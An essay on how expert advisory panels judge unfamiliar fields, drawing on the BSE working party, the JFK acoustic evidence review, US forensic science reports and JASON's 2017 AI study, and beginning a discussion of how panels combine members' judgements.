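### Getting sick cattle out of the food supply

Until the summer of 1988, farmers could sell cattle with symptoms of BSE for human food. Officials at the agriculture ministry had proposed destroying these animals and compensating the owners, but ministers hesitated and turned to the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson. He suggested a panel of experts.

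The working party first met on 20 June. In a letter that the ministry received two days later, the members recommended slaughtering and destroying all cattle suspected of having BSE, and the policy began on 8 August. In November they recommended banning milk from suspect cattle and indefinitely extending the government's temporary ban on feeding cattle and sheep the remains of other ruminants. Both measures came into force on 30 December, according to Hansard (1989).

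The first letter was probably the most useful thing the working party did, and writing it didn't require a specialist. Nobody knew whether people could catch BSE from food, and any competent doctor or vet could see that this was a reason not to eat visibly sick animals. The ministry's own officials had already seen this, but the four outsiders had enough standing to settle the matter and didn't have to find the compensation in a departmental budget. Under Watson's rule they had authority here, because they needed only ordinary medical and veterinary caution.

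### The ministry's epidemiology

The members delivered their final report on 9 February 1989. Its account of how the epidemic began came from John Wilesmith, the head of epidemiology at the ministry's Central Veterinary Laboratory. The Inquiry found that the working party had included this account without independent review and had presented the report as its own. A minister assured Parliament that the report was "the committee's own" and that the government was publishing it unamended.

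Wilesmith was right about the most important point, that feed was spreading the disease. The affected herds had little in common except their feed, which contained meat and bone meal, a protein supplement made from animal remains. Because of this finding, the ministry had banned ruminant protein in cattle feed in July 1988, and the ban eventually reduced the number of cases.

His explanation of how the feed had become infectious was weaker. He proposed that the infection came from sheep with scrapie, and that changes in rendering, the process of cooking carcasses down into fat and meal, had allowed more of the agent to survive. The Inquiry rejected the rendering explanation because no rendering method had ever destroyed the agent completely. It thought BSE had more likely begun in the 1970s with a new mutation in a single cow or other animal. Renderers then turned infected cattle into feed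 for more cattle, so the infection multiplied for years before anyone noticed.

This mattered for human health because much of the reassurance rested on the comparison with scrapie, which had been present in Britain for over 200 years without any evidence that people caught it. That record was encouraging if BSE was scrapie in a new host, but it counted for much less if BSE was something else or if scrapie had changed when it entered cattle.

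The ministry's view that the cases had a single common source also supported optimistic forecasts. When the report came out, 2,888 cattle had confirmed BSE. A minister told Parliament that new cases would probably stay at current levels until 1993 and fall to a low level by 1996, if cattle didn't infect one another. But vets confirmed more than 36,000 cases in 1992 alone.

A specialist in spongiform encephalopathies might have caught the weak step in the argument about people, because researchers in the field already knew from animal experiments that these agents can behave differently after passing into a new species. But such a specialist would not necessarily have noticed the problem with the herd data. Checking that data was a job for an independent epidemiologist, and the working party could have sent the chapter to one without giving them a seat on the panel. The error in the herd data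 was therefore mainly a failure of procedure, because the members should have had the borrowed chapter reviewed like any other evidence.

Access to good data was still a source of complaint in 1996, when Patel reported in *Times Higher Education* that critics called the statistics on BSE "woefully inadequate".

### What went into a beefburger

The working party treated healthy-looking cattle differently from sick ones. Its members suggested that baby food makers avoid bovine thymus and offal, by which they meant the brain, spinal cord, spleen and intestines. They recommended nothing similar for older children or adults, and thought the risks as then understood didn't justify special labels on products containing brain or spleen.

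The working party's members did not know that mechanically recovered meat could contain spinal cord. After butchers had cut the meat from a carcass, machines stripped the remaining scraps from the bones under pressure, and manufacturers put the resulting paste into cheap burgers, sausages and pies. The bones included the backbone, sometimes with pieces of cord still attached. The cord is among the most infectious tissues in an animal with BSE, and it can be infectious before the animal looks ill. Even people who never bought brain could therefore eat nervous tissue without knowing it.

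Having a specialist on the panel might not have prevented this, because a laboratory researcher on scrapie might have known exactly how infectious spinal cord was without knowing that it got into burgers. The members could have learned that from a meat inspector or a food technologist, or by asking the ministry to trace every part of a carcass from the slaughterhouse to its final use. They could have done either without knowing in advance that mechanically recovered meat was a problem.

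The government soon went further than the members had advised. In June 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, announced a ban on using brain, spinal cord, thymus, spleen and tonsils from any cattle in human food. According to Hansard (1989), he introduced it as a better way to carry out the advice on baby food, and added that it would also deal with "a separate problem", cattle that were incubating the disease without symptoms. This second problem was by far the larger one for the public, because the slaughter policy did not cover animals that looked healthy. The Inquiry considered the ban a vital precaution and faulted the government for playing down its importance to public health.

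The ban worked only if slaughterhouse staff removed the spinal cord, and for years many of them did so carelessly. By then the government had a standing committee that included specialists in these diseases, but they too were misinformed. David Tyrrell, who chaired it from 1990 to 1995, told the Inquiry that its scientists had believed high-risk tissue was staying out of food, and so had endorsed assurances in 1990 that beef was safe. Farmers Weekly's *Government ‘misled’ scientists over BSE controls* reported that they realised the controls were failing only in 1995, when cases kept rising among cattle born after the 1988 feed ban. According to Farmers Weekly's *Scientists ‘pressured’ to proclaim British beef safe* (1998), Tyrrell said they had received "a falsely reassuring picture" and that too few inspectors visited slaughterhouses. In December 1995, after inspectors had found cord left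 in carcasses, the government finally banned mechanically recovered meat from cattle backbones.

Tyrrell's committee provides the best evidence in the BSE case against relying on specialists alone. It had much of the expertise that Southwood's lacked, but it made a similar mistake about the same tissue because its members also depended on officials for facts about slaughterhouses. Visiting a few slaughterhouses unannounced in 1990 would probably have taught the committee more than adding another virologist.

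### The word "remote"

The working party concluded that the risk of BSE spreading to humans appeared "remote". The members told the Inquiry that they had used the word as doctors do. A surgeon may call a complication remote, meaning that it is unlikely, and still take trouble to prevent it. Many readers of the report took the word to mean that there was practically nothing to worry about.

On the day of publication, MacGregor first told Parliament that the risk "appears remote", which was faithful to the report. Later in the same answer he called it "very remote", without "appears", which made a provisional judgement sound more like a fact. He also described the government's further measures as "extreme prudence".

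A fifth member who specialised in scrapie might have argued for a different estimate, but once the panel had settled on "remote", that member would have been no better than the others at predicting how a farmer or minister would read it. The panel could have tested the wording by asking an outside reader to explain it in her own words. The members could also have stated what their estimate depended on, for example that they thought the risk remote if BSE behaved like scrapie in humans and if infected tissue stayed out of food. They had no data from which to calculate a probability, so a number would have given a false impression of precision.

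Readers should have inferred from the advice on baby food that "remote" did not mean negligible. But the members gave no clear reason for protecting only infants, so the advice was easy to take as a gesture of special care for babies. To explain it, they would have had to decide whether the same reasoning applied to a five-year-old.

Southwood was more worried about injected medicines than readers of the report would have guessed. Manufacturers used material from cattle in some vaccines and other injected medicines, and an injection bypasses the defences of the gut. The official committees on medicines agreed with the working party that this risk appeared remote, and advised new guidance for manufacturers as a precaution. In July 1989, five months after delivering the report, Southwood wrote privately to Tyrrell that he had his anxiety about injections "very much in mind". Farmers Weekly's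 *Government adviser saw BSE risk to humans in 1989* adds that some medicines contained cattle serum until 1991. Southwood may still have believed his report, since one can think a risk small and worry about it. But the officials and doctors who relied on the report would have understood "remote" better if they had known he was worried.

### The forgotten warning

The members had written that if their assessment was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious". They were right to include this warning, which was unusually frank for an official report. MacGregor repeated it to Parliament in March 1989 but said only "serious". When he announced the offal ban in June, he recalled that the working party regarded the risk as remote, but he left out the warning.

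According to the Inquiry, ministers and officials in the following years cited the report as though it had shown scientifically that the risk was remote, and overlooked its warning. Meanwhile, in May 1990, vets announced that a domestic cat had died of a spongiform encephalopathy. Scrapie was not known to infect cats naturally, so the case weakened the argument that BSE would affect only the same species as scrapie.

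By then the working party had dissolved, and none of its members had the job of withdrawing or revising the report. Having a specialist help write the report could not have solved this problem. The members could have listed the findings that would require a fresh assessment, such as the disease appearing in a new species, and said who should carry it out. Without this, anyone who wanted to reopen the question had to argue against a published report by four distinguished scientists.

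### Would a specialist have written a different report?

Specialists in spongiform encephalopathies received the report well when it came out in 1989, as the Inquiry acknowledged. They could have pointed out any obvious mistake they saw, so their approval counts against the simplest version of the story, in which four amateurs got wrong what experts in the field already knew. But this evidence is weaker than it seems, because a specialist who finds a finished report reasonable hasn't necessarily checked the herd data or asked what sausages contain. A specialist who attended the meetings would have had more chances to object.

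In 1998 the Inquiry's staff asked the working party's members whether their report might have been different if they had been able to read Richard Kimberlin's papers on BSE and scrapie. Kimberlin, a former director of the Neuropathogenesis Unit in Edinburgh, was one of Britain's leading researchers on scrapie. *Catalogue of papers and correspondence of Sir Richard Southwood FRS* (Alton and Thibeaud, 2002) lists the members' replies among letters that show how strongly they disputed the Inquiry's criticisms.

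In October 1998 Southwood wrote that he knew of no harsh criticism of the working party and saw no purpose in attending the Inquiry's second phase. In December he received 14 pages of potential criticisms. Over the next year the Inquiry withdrew several and reworded others. The members' side asked the Inquiry to apply the Bolam test, a rule from English medical law under which a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. The Inquiry refused in June 2000.

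The members would have had a good case under that test, given how specialists had received the report. But the test is for deciding blame, and a panel can meet its profession's standards and still give misleading advice. The Inquiry had to judge the adequacy of the response by what people knew at the time, which protected the members from some hindsight. This gives them little protection on mechanically recovered meat, because people in the meat trade knew in 1988 what the machines did.

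### Who joined the later committees

The working party had asked for more expertise in its first letter, in June 1988, when it recommended a committee to advise on research into these diseases. The government set up the committee in February 1989, the same month the working party delivered its final report. Kimberlin, a leading specialist, joined it. If ministers had acted as quickly on this recommendation as they did on the slaughter of sick cattle, Southwood would have had a group of specialists to consult for about half a year.

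That committee, under Tyrrell, was asked to advise only on research. In April 1990 the government turned it into the Spongiform Encephalopathy Advisory Committee (SEAC), which also took over Southwood's role of advising on the disease more broadly. The table shows how the membership changed.

| Committee | Task | Members |
|---|---|---|
| Southwood Working Party, 1988–89 | Implications of BSE for animals and people | A zoologist, a virologist, a neurologist and a vet |
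| Tyrrell Committee, 1989–90 | Research needs and priorities | A virologist, a neurologist, a leading scrapie researcher and the directors of two animal-disease laboratories |
| SEAC in April 1996 | All matters relating to spongiform encephalopathies | Among others, a medical microbiologist, a neurologist who ran the national CJD surveillance unit, a neuropathologist and two virologists |
| SEAC from February 1998 | The same, with revised terms of reference | 18 members, including new experts in neuropathology, epidemiology, genetics and gut disease, and a representative of the public interest |

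The Tyrrell Committee brought in knowledge of the disease, but two of its five members ran laboratories that could expect to do some of the research it would recommend. One of those laboratories belonged to the agriculture ministry. This new difficulty is hard to avoid in a small field, where the people who know which experiments are worth doing would also do them.

SEAC remained strongest in laboratory science and clinical medicine. In 1997 an MP asked which public health experts had served on it under Tyrrell. The minister named Tyrrell and three other medical doctors, a neuropathologist, a microbiologist and a neurologist (Hansard, 1997). All four were eminent in their fields, but none specialised mainly in public health. Tyrrell's successor, John Pattison, had strengthened the scientific side further. Four new members joined in December 1995, among them the virologist Jeffrey Almond,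 whose laboratory had worked on BSE for more than five years. Hansard (1996) lists him with a second virologist, Fred Brown.

The link between BSE and the new human disease led officials to review the committee. Their list of the fields it should cover appears in a draft annual report enclosed with *Letter from Gaynor Kerr to Dr R G Will* (Kerr, 1998). The list includes epidemiology, public health practice, genetics and gut immunology alongside the laboratory and veterinary subjects, and the officials asked for it to be revised regularly as knowledge of the diseases grew. They also proposed fixed terms, usually of three years, with a maximum of two terms. Four members had served for more than six years, and Hansard (1998) records that they received one more.

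Farmers Weekly's *Six new members join BSE advisors* (1998) describes Roy Anderson, one of the six people appointed in February 1998, as a head of zoology. Southwood had also been a professor of zoology, but Anderson was known for mathematical models of how infections spread through populations. Anyone choosing members by department would have treated the two as equivalent, although Anderson had the skills to test an epidemiological chapter like Wilesmith's.

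Even the new list had no place for someone who knew slaughterhouses or rendering plants. SEAC filled the gap with a study that the ministry had commissioned from a food research association. The study, which SEAC considered in July 1997, traced how cattle and sheep tissue had moved through those industries between 1980 and 1995. Much of it relied on anecdotes, and the members wanted to validate the information before publication. Southwood's panel could have used both the tracing and the checking nine years earlier.

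### The Inquiry's lessons for using advisory committees

The Inquiry addressed most of its lessons to the departments that use committees. A department should write precise terms of reference and explain why it wants advice, then choose members who can give it. Members should state their reasons and assumptions in language a layperson can follow. The department also needs enough scientific staff of its own to understand the advice and check its reasoning before relying on it.

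The last demand is the hardest to meet, since governments often appoint a committee because they lack the knowledge. Meeting it would have helped with some of the 1989 errors. A doctor at the health department could have asked why babies needed protection from cattle brain and adults did not. But the agriculture ministry could hardly have provided an independent check on the epidemiology, because its laboratory had produced it.

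The Inquiry also advised against asking a committee to choose a policy when the choice depends on matters outside its members' expertise. It said the committee should instead describe the options and their likely consequences, and ministers should decide. Southwood's panel had to judge both how large the risk was and what the government should do. When the panel recommended no general ban on offal, readers couldn't tell whether it thought the offal was harmless or a ban would be out of proportion to the risk.

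SEAC had already tried the other approach in December 1997. Researchers had fed cattle 100 grams of infected brain and later found infectivity in the dorsal root ganglia, clusters of nerve cells that stay with the backbone when a butcher removes the meat. The committee thought the danger to consumers extremely small. It told ministers to inform the public immediately and gave them measures to consider if they found the risk unacceptable. The ministers required the removal of bones from all beef from cattle over six months old. Many people thought this excessive, but they could challenge the ministers' decision without disputing the committee's estimate. The separation between advice and decision was less complete in practice than on paper, since governments had until then accepted all of SEAC's advice.

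In 2001, during Britain's epidemic of foot and mouth disease, Ferguson-Smith said that the Inquiry's report was in danger of becoming a "£26m doorstop" and that the task force in charge of the epidemic had overlooked its recommendations, as Just Food reported. Parts of the report agree closely with later official guidance. Under the British government's *Code of practice for scientific advisory committees and councils* (2021), a committee should be clear about its role before it starts work and bear in mind that policy decisions also depend on factors other than its advice.

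## When outsiders judge another field: acoustics, forensic science and early AI

The BSE working party had to work out its own answer about a disease none of its members had studied. Governments also ask outsiders to judge claims that a field's experts have already made. This should be easier, since the experts have set out their evidence and the panel only has to look for flaws in it. American panels have judged such claims about the acoustics of gunshots, the methods of crime laboratories and the prospects of AI, and they did much better with the first two than with the third.

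### Gunshots on a police recording

In 1979 a committee of the US House of Representatives concluded that two gunmen had probably fired at President John F. Kennedy in Dallas in November 1963. Much of its case rested on a police radio recording. A microphone, presumably on a police motorcycle, had stuck open for about five and a half minutes around the time of the shooting, and a dictation machine recorded the transmission. Nobody could pick out gunshots by ear because the suspicious sounds resembled static.

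Acoustics experts at the engineering firm Bolt Beranek and Newman searched the police recording for echoes of gunshots. The sound of a shot reaches a microphone directly and then again as it bounces off nearby buildings, with delays that depend on where the gun and the microphone are. In August 1978 the team fired test shots in Dealey Plaza, where Kennedy was shot, and recorded them at 36 positions along his motorcade's route. They compared 432 test recordings with the police recording and counted the peaks that coincided to within six thousandths of a second. They identified four probable shots and gave a 50 percent chance that the third came from the "grassy knoll", a slope beside the road, rather than from the book depository where Lee Harvey Oswald had worked.

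Mark Weiss and Ernest Aschkenasy of Queens College in New York then calculated the echoes for positions between the test microphones, which let them narrow the margin to one thousandth of a second. After this, both teams put the probability of a shot from the knoll at 95 percent.

The FBI disagreed, and the Justice Department asked the National Research Council, the arm of the National Academies that then ran their studies, to review the work. The Council appointed 12 people under Norman Ramsey, a Harvard physicist. They included the physicists Luis Alvarez, Robert Dicke and Richard Garwin and the statistician Herman Chernoff. The panel knew something about recordings and guns, because Charles Rader was an expert in digital signal processing and Alfred Johnson came from the federal firearms bureau's laboratory. But none of the members was known for locating gunshots from their echoes, which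 few people had tried.

### What the physicists and statisticians noticed

The members sent out questions in advance and met the original analysts over two days in early 1981. By the end of the meeting, none of them believed the analyses had demonstrated a shot from the knoll, according to the National Research Council's *Report of the Committee on Ballistic Acoustics* (1982). Most of their objections came from general experience with experiments. For example, Weiss and Aschkenasy had used their method only on the suspected knoll shot, and not on the shots from the book depository, where everyone agreed there had been a gunman. Nobody knew, therefore, whether the method could find a real shot in such a noisy recording. The first team had ignored some large peaks and kept others that barely rose above the noise, without giving a rule that anyone else could follow.

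The teams had also misread their own statistics. They calculated that random noise would produce such a good match about 5 percent of the time, and wrongly concluded that there was a 95 percent chance of gunfire from the knoll. The committee illustrated the error with a card game in which the dealer has about a 4 percent chance of getting three aces. If he gets them on the first deal, he isn't 96 percent likely to be a cheat, because that probability also depends on how likely he was to cheat before anyone saw the cards.

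Even the 5 percent figure was doubtful. The calculation assumed that noise peaks occur at random, although static often comes in bursts. It also didn't account for Weiss and Aschkenasy having adjusted the gunman's assumed position until the echoes fitted best. After correcting for this and several smaller errors, the committee found that the chance of an accidental match could be as high as 22 percent.

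These criticisms showed that the evidence for a second gunman was weak, but they did not rule out that the sounds were shots. The members therefore kept working, partly to challenge their own conclusion.

### The amateur's observation

The deciding clue came from Steve Barber, a private citizen in Mansfield, Ohio. In July 1979 an adult magazine included a copy of the recording as a cut-out record, and Barber played it repeatedly. Where the shots were supposed to be, he made out a faint voice saying "Hold everything secure".

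The Dallas police used two radio channels that day, one for ordinary police business and one for the motorcade. The stuck microphone was transmitting on the ordinary channel. On the motorcade channel, the police chief orders the cars to the hospital just after the shooting. About a minute later the county sheriff, Bill Decker, says "hold everything secure". If a police radio near the stuck microphone was playing the motorcade channel aloud, the sheriff's words would also be faintly audible on the recording of the ordinary channel. Any sounds recorded there at the same moment as his words would have come about a minute too late to be the assassination shots.

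The committee could not tell by listening whether the two phrases were the same. With the FBI's help, it made spectrograms of them, which show how strong each frequency is from moment to moment, and the two matched. The members also considered whether the recording needle might have jumped back and recorded the sheriff's words over an earlier passage. They examined the grooves under a microscope and found that strong radio tones on the first channel had suppressed parts of the faint phrase. That would happen only if the voice and the tones had arrived by radio at the same time.

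The sirens were also evidence against a second gunman. A microphone on a motorcycle in the motorcade should have picked them up soon after the shooting, but none is audible for about two minutes after the supposed shots. Several then grow louder and fade, as though they were passing a parked motorcycle. James Bowles, who had supervised the police department's communications, suggested that the microphone was at a command post near the Trade Mart, the building where Kennedy had been due to speak. The committee found that this location fitted the siren sounds much better than one in the motorcade.

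In 1982 the members unanimously rejected the acoustic evidence. James Barger, who had led the first analysis, accepted that Barber's phrase was the same on both recordings but doubted that the committee had lined them up correctly.

### The challenge and the rebuttal

Nearly two decades later, a scientist at an agricultural research laboratory in Texas, also an outsider to acoustics, challenged both the statistics and the timing. In *Echo correlation analysis and the acoustic evidence in the Kennedy assassination revisited*, Thomas (2001) calculated that random noise had at most a 3.7 percent chance of producing the match. He argued that the committee had been too strict because it treated the air temperature and the motorcycle's speed as though the analysts could have chosen any value, and because it corrected twice for their deliberate alignment of the first peaks.

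Thomas also pointed out that the best matches for five suspected shots came from test microphones in the right order along the route, spaced as expected for a motorcycle travelling at 18.8 kilometres an hour. The president's car had averaged about 18 kilometres an hour. This is his most striking evidence, but the original team had already considered whether matches fitted a plausible path when deciding which to keep.

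Thomas based his timing on a clearer phrase heard on both channels, a policeman asking whether to hold the traffic on Stemmons, a motorway. On the motorcade channel, he placed it 180 seconds after the order to go to the hospital. On the other channel, it came 171 seconds after the supposed shots, or 179 after correcting for the machine's speed, which would put the shots at the right moment. To explain the sheriff's words, he relied on the jumping needle that the committee had ruled out.

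Four former members and a colleague replied in the same journal. In *Synchronization of the acoustic evidence in the assassination of President Kennedy*, Linsker, Garwin and colleagues (2005) used the mains hum on each copy to work out its speed. They found that the order to go to the hospital came 211 seconds of recording before the traffic phrase, while the first supposed shot came about 180 seconds before it. That put the sounds at least 31 seconds after the order, too late to be the shots. The true gap was longer, because the machine recording the motorcade channel could stop during silences. The sheriff's words gave a delay of 61 seconds, so the two methods agree if the machine stopped for about 30 seconds in all. A bell-like tone follows the sheriff's words by 7.7 seconds on one recording and 7.8 on the other, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

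Thomas took the figure of 180 seconds from the committee's own report, and it was wrong. The committee had used a copy on which the playback needle sometimes jumped back and repeated a passage, and it had subtracted 18 seconds for the repeats. The panel of eminent physicists did not realise that the office dictation machine's mechanism then forced the needle to skip forward by about as much as it had jumped back, so most of the 18 seconds belonged in the total. Michael O'Dell, an independent researcher, had also noticed the forward skips. The committee's mistake made its case look weaker than it was and gave Thomas one of his best arguments.

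Linsker and colleagues did not answer Thomas's calculation of the odds, and he may be right that the committee was too strict. But however well the sounds match a gunshot, they can't be from the assassination if they came after Kennedy had been shot.

The argument has continued. Thomas replied, and *Acoustic synchronization* (Linsker, Garwin and colleagues, 2006) answered him. In 2021 Josiah Thompson, a long-standing critic of the official account, published *Last Second in Dallas*. A favourable review in The Brooklyn Rail, *Josiah Thompson’s Last Second in Dallas* (2021), presents the book as partly about confirmation bias and Luis Alvarez. Alvarez had published a paper in 1976 arguing that the film of the assassination was compatible with a shot from behind, so he already had a view when he came to the recording. *The Ghost of the Grassy Knoll Gunman* (Nalli, 2021) dismissed Thompson's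 book as a futile search for a signal in noise. *Newest Evidence Confirms and Corroborates the JFK Acoustics … Again* (Thomas, 2023) cites new measurements made for Thompson as proof that the committee was wrong.

Alvarez's opinion matters less because the finding doesn't depend on the members' judgement. Anyone with copies of the recordings can check the timing, and the copies used for the 2005 paper were put online for that purpose.

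### Crime laboratories and their error rates

The Ramsey committee examined one use of a new technique, but two later panels reviewed methods that American courts had accepted for decades. In these methods, a forensic examiner compares a fingerprint from a crime scene with a suspect's, or the scratches on two bullets, and judges whether they have the same source. Courts relied largely on the examiner's training and experience. In 2004 FBI examiners wrongly matched a print from the Madrid train bombings to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. A court-appointed expert agreed, but Spanish police traced the print to another man.

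The National Research Council's *Strengthening Forensic Science in the United States* (2009) came from a committee of 17 led by Harry Edwards, a federal appeals judge, and Constantine Gatsonis, a biostatistician. Its members included lawyers, statisticians and chemists, but also medical examiners and the head of Virginia's state forensic laboratories. They reviewed the research and heard evidence from people in the field. They found that no forensic method except DNA analysis had been rigorously shown to link evidence to a particular person or object consistently and with a high degree of certainty. They recommended that Congress create an independent national institute to fund research and set standards.

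The President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of scientists and engineers who advise the White House, published *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* in 2016. Led by the geneticist Eric Lander, the council reviewed more than 2,000 papers and took advice from judges, lawyers and statisticians. It concluded that a method based on an examiner's judgement is valid only if researchers have measured how often examiners using it make mistakes.

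An examiner's statement that two prints match means little unless we know how often examiners declare a match between prints from different people. Examiners can't learn this rate even from long experience, because in ordinary casework nobody can tell them for certain which of their answers were right. To measure it, researchers have to give examiners pairs of prints whose origin the researchers already know, then count the mistakes. This is called a black-box study because it measures the examiners' answers without studying how they reached them.

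The best-known example is a fingerprint study by Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), which the FBI supported. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match six times in about 4,000 usable comparisons of prints from different people. Far more often, they wrongly ruled out a match, doing so for 7.5 percent of the true matches. The president's advisers left out the inconclusive answers and calculated a rate of about one false match in 600, but given the size of the study, the rate could be as high as one in 306. They accepted fingerprint comparison as valid but wanted juries to hear about the errors. They rejected bite-mark comparison and doubted that anyone could make it valid.

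For firearms, the council found only one suitable study. Researchers at Ames Laboratory in Iowa had asked 218 examiners to compare cartridge cases. The examiners made 22 false matches in 2,178 comparisons of cases from different guns. The council wanted others to repeat the result before it called the method valid.

### "They have never worked in a crime laboratory"

Prosecutors and many forensic practitioners reacted angrily to the 2016 report. The National District Attorneys Association objected that the council lacked experience of forensic work and had disregarded much of the existing research. The FBI complained that the council had invented its own criteria for validity. The attorney general, Loretta Lynch, said the Justice Department would not adopt the report's recommendations on what evidence courts should admit.

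The president's council did lack forensic experience, as its critics complained, but that doesn't explain its main conclusion. The 2009 committee included several members with long forensic careers, and it also found that the research behind most methods was inadequate. The two panels were not fully independent, since Edwards also advised the council. Still, if only outsiders thought fingerprint examiners needed testing, the practitioners on the 2009 committee would presumably have objected.

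The council also asked its critics for any studies it had missed, and the Justice Department eventually replied that it had none to add. Such a request is a better test of an outside panel than its members' careers, because if the council had missed evidence through ignorance of the field, people who knew the field could have supplied it.

Practical experience matters in interpreting the figures. In the Ames study, examiners called 735 of the 2,178 comparisons inconclusive. The table shows how the error rate changes when those answers are treated differently.

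| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | Rate of error |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out, as the council did | 22 of 1,443 | 1.5 percent |
| Count them as acceptable answers | 22 of 2,178 | 1.0 percent |
| Count them as mistakes | 757 of 2,178 | 35 percent |

Statistics alone can't show which of these is fairest. If the marks on a cartridge case are too faint to compare, "inconclusive" is the right answer. But if an examiner answers "inconclusive" because she knows she is being tested, when she would have given a definite answer in a real case, the study overstates her accuracy. Someone who has worked in a laboratory can better judge how often each happens, although she also has a stake in the answer.

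Practitioners could also point out that laboratories usually have a second examiner check a match. In the fingerprint study, no two examiners made the same false match, so an independent check would probably have caught all six errors. But a checker who knows what the first examiner decided may just agree, as happened at the FBI in the Mayfield case. A panel has to find out what the second examiner sees before starting the check in order to judge how much protection it provides.

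The official response to both reports was limited. Congress never created the institute. The Justice Department and the federal standards agency set up a national commission in 2013, but the department let it lapse in 2017. In 2021 the department published a long rejection of the 2016 report. Most courts kept admitting the evidence, though some restricted what examiners could claim. In 2023, for example, Maryland's highest court ruled that an examiner should not have told a jury that bullets came from the defendant's gun.

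The outsiders' demand for measurements had more effect on research, where practitioners helped to produce the numbers. In a later study of 173 firearms examiners, the FBI and Ames Laboratory found false matches in 0.7 percent of bullet comparisons and 0.9 percent of cartridge case comparisons. These rates are reassuring, but they are subject to the same uncertainty about inconclusive answers and about volunteers who know they are taking a test.

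### JASON's study of artificial intelligence

JASON is a group of academic scientists, many of them physicists, who have advised the US government on technical and often secret questions since 1960. In 2016 the Defense Department asked it to explain recent advances in AI and how they might relate to artificial general intelligence (AGI). JASON took AGI to mean machines that could perform any task a human might do. Its members heard briefings, largely from academic researchers, and considered only unclassified basic research. JASON's report, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), lists no authors, so readers can't check how much each author knew about AI.

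JASON described the technology of the time well, explaining how fast graphics chips and large collections of labelled data had revived neural networks, an idea several decades old. It also recognized that neural networks did badly on reliability, maintainability and resistance to attack, all of which the Defense Department needs in its equipment. JASON attributed this to how the networks work. A network approximates a function with millions of dimensions, and the shapes involved are so intricate that people have little intuition for where it will fail. This explanation has held up well, as neural networks are now far more capable but their developers still struggle to predict when the networks will make a mistake or misbehave.

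The passages on AGI have aged badly. JASON wrote that the supposed existential threats from AI "seem at best uninformed" to most computer scientists. It described AGI as a small research area whose fame was out of proportion to its success, and found "no present signs of any corresponding revolution in AGI". It added that the techniques behind the current boom might affect AGI "only modestly".

The remark about present signs is defensible as a description of January 2017, when no system could do more than a narrow range of tasks. But the executive summary also mentioned that neural networks had surpassed humans at the board game Go, which people had long thought would require roughly this kind of general intelligence. JASON could have treated this as a reason to doubt its ability to say what neural networks would never do.

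JASON was wrong to expect that the techniques would matter only modestly. In June 2017, five months after the report, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. Developers trained larger and larger versions on text, and found that one model could translate, write programs and answer examination questions. By 2026 the leading models could prove new theorems and complete long programming jobs with little supervision. One can still dispute whether this is AGI, since JASON's definition covers any task at all, but the progress towards it came from these techniques.

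In 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives, including two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The phrase "at best uninformed" no longer describes the people who worry about this risk, though the signatures don't prove that the risk is large.

But JASON was too confident about self-driving vehicles. It wrote that they had become practical and that policy now limited them more than technology did. Engineers then spent years on unusual situations that the vehicles could not handle, and several well-funded companies gave up. Waymo, Google's sister company, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area. JASON had been too doubtful about another application of neural networks, so general scepticism can't explain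 both mistakes.

JASON does not seem to have based its view of AGI on its own analysis. It reported what most computer scientists supposedly thought, without citing a survey, and quoted a panel of prominent AI researchers who had found "no cause for concern" about an imminent threat. The panel had thought it unlikely that machines with lasting goals of their own would appear in the near future. JASON thus took its conclusion from specialists, much as the BSE working party took its epidemiology. Adding a few mainstream AI researchers to the group might not have helped, since many of them also expected slower progress. A researcher who took AGI seriously could at least have asked what evidence would change the others' minds.

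News coverage left out what caution the study contained. ITPro's headline, *US scientists rule out AI as a threat to humanity*, presented a remark about computer scientists' opinions as a finding, though JASON had done no work that could rule out such a threat. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its long-running contract with JASON for reasons unrelated to this study, and the agency that manages America's nuclear weapons took the group on.

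### Which skills carried over

The outsiders did best when they asked whether a method had passed a fair test. A missing control is a fault in any experimental science, and confusing a 5 percent chance of coincidence with a 95 percent chance of gunfire is a mistake in any field that uses probabilities. Ballantyne's evidence on transfer would predict this success, because the task closely resembled work that physicists and statisticians do every day. Logic also carried over, as when the Ramsey committee needed very little acoustics to see that a sound recorded a minute after the assassination could not be one of the shots.

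Specialists may even be worse than outsiders at asking about error rates. An examiner who has compared fingerprints for 20 years has good reason to trust her own judgment, and a request for her error rate can sound like an insult. Outsiders have less to lose by asking, but they are also less likely to notice when a simple question has a complicated answer, as with the inconclusive cartridge-case comparisons.

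The Ramsey committee could make another spectrogram, and the president's advisers could count errors, but JASON was forecasting and had no experiment that would show what neural networks would do in ten years. Its members had to rely on the opinions of people in the field, and their training in physics did not help them judge which to trust.

The Ramsey committee's members also lacked practical knowledge. They did not know how the dictation machine moved its needle, and they needed a police supervisor to suggest where the motorcycle had been. Such gaps are dangerous because members are unaware of them. The committee's error did no harm, partly because its main argument used a different copy of the recording and partly because the error happened to count against the committee's conclusion.

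These are only a few famous cases, and the Ramsey committee had an unusually narrow question and a physical recording to measure. But an AI company's board will face both kinds of question. If the company reports that its new model gives beginners no useful help in growing a virus, a physicist or statistician on the board can ask how the beginners did without the model and how large an effect the experiment could have missed. If the company asks whether next year's model will be dangerous, the same member is in much the same position as JASON in 2017.

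## Combining members' judgements: votes, assigned roles and performance weights

JASON's members had no good way to tell which AI researchers to believe about the future of the field. A panel faces the same problem with its own members. If a virologist, a statistician and a lawyer disagree about whether an AI model could help someone grow a virus, the panel has to turn their views into one piece of advice. Giving each an equal say counts the lawyer's opinion on virology as much as the virologist's, but ignoring the lawyer could mean missing a good objection.

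A consensus committee deals with this by talking until everyone can sign the same text. Members can informally defer to the virologist on virology, but they can also defer to whoever is most senior or least willing to compromise, and a reader of the finished report can't tell which happened. Colson and Cooke (2018) warn in *Expert Elicitation* that methods relying on group interaction can fail to overcome such dynamics.

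### Voting at the Food and Drug Administration

The FDA's advisory committees often vote, for instance on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks. They usually don't vote when the agency only wants advice on designing a trial. Permanent and temporary members vote, while others, such as industry representatives, only join the discussion.

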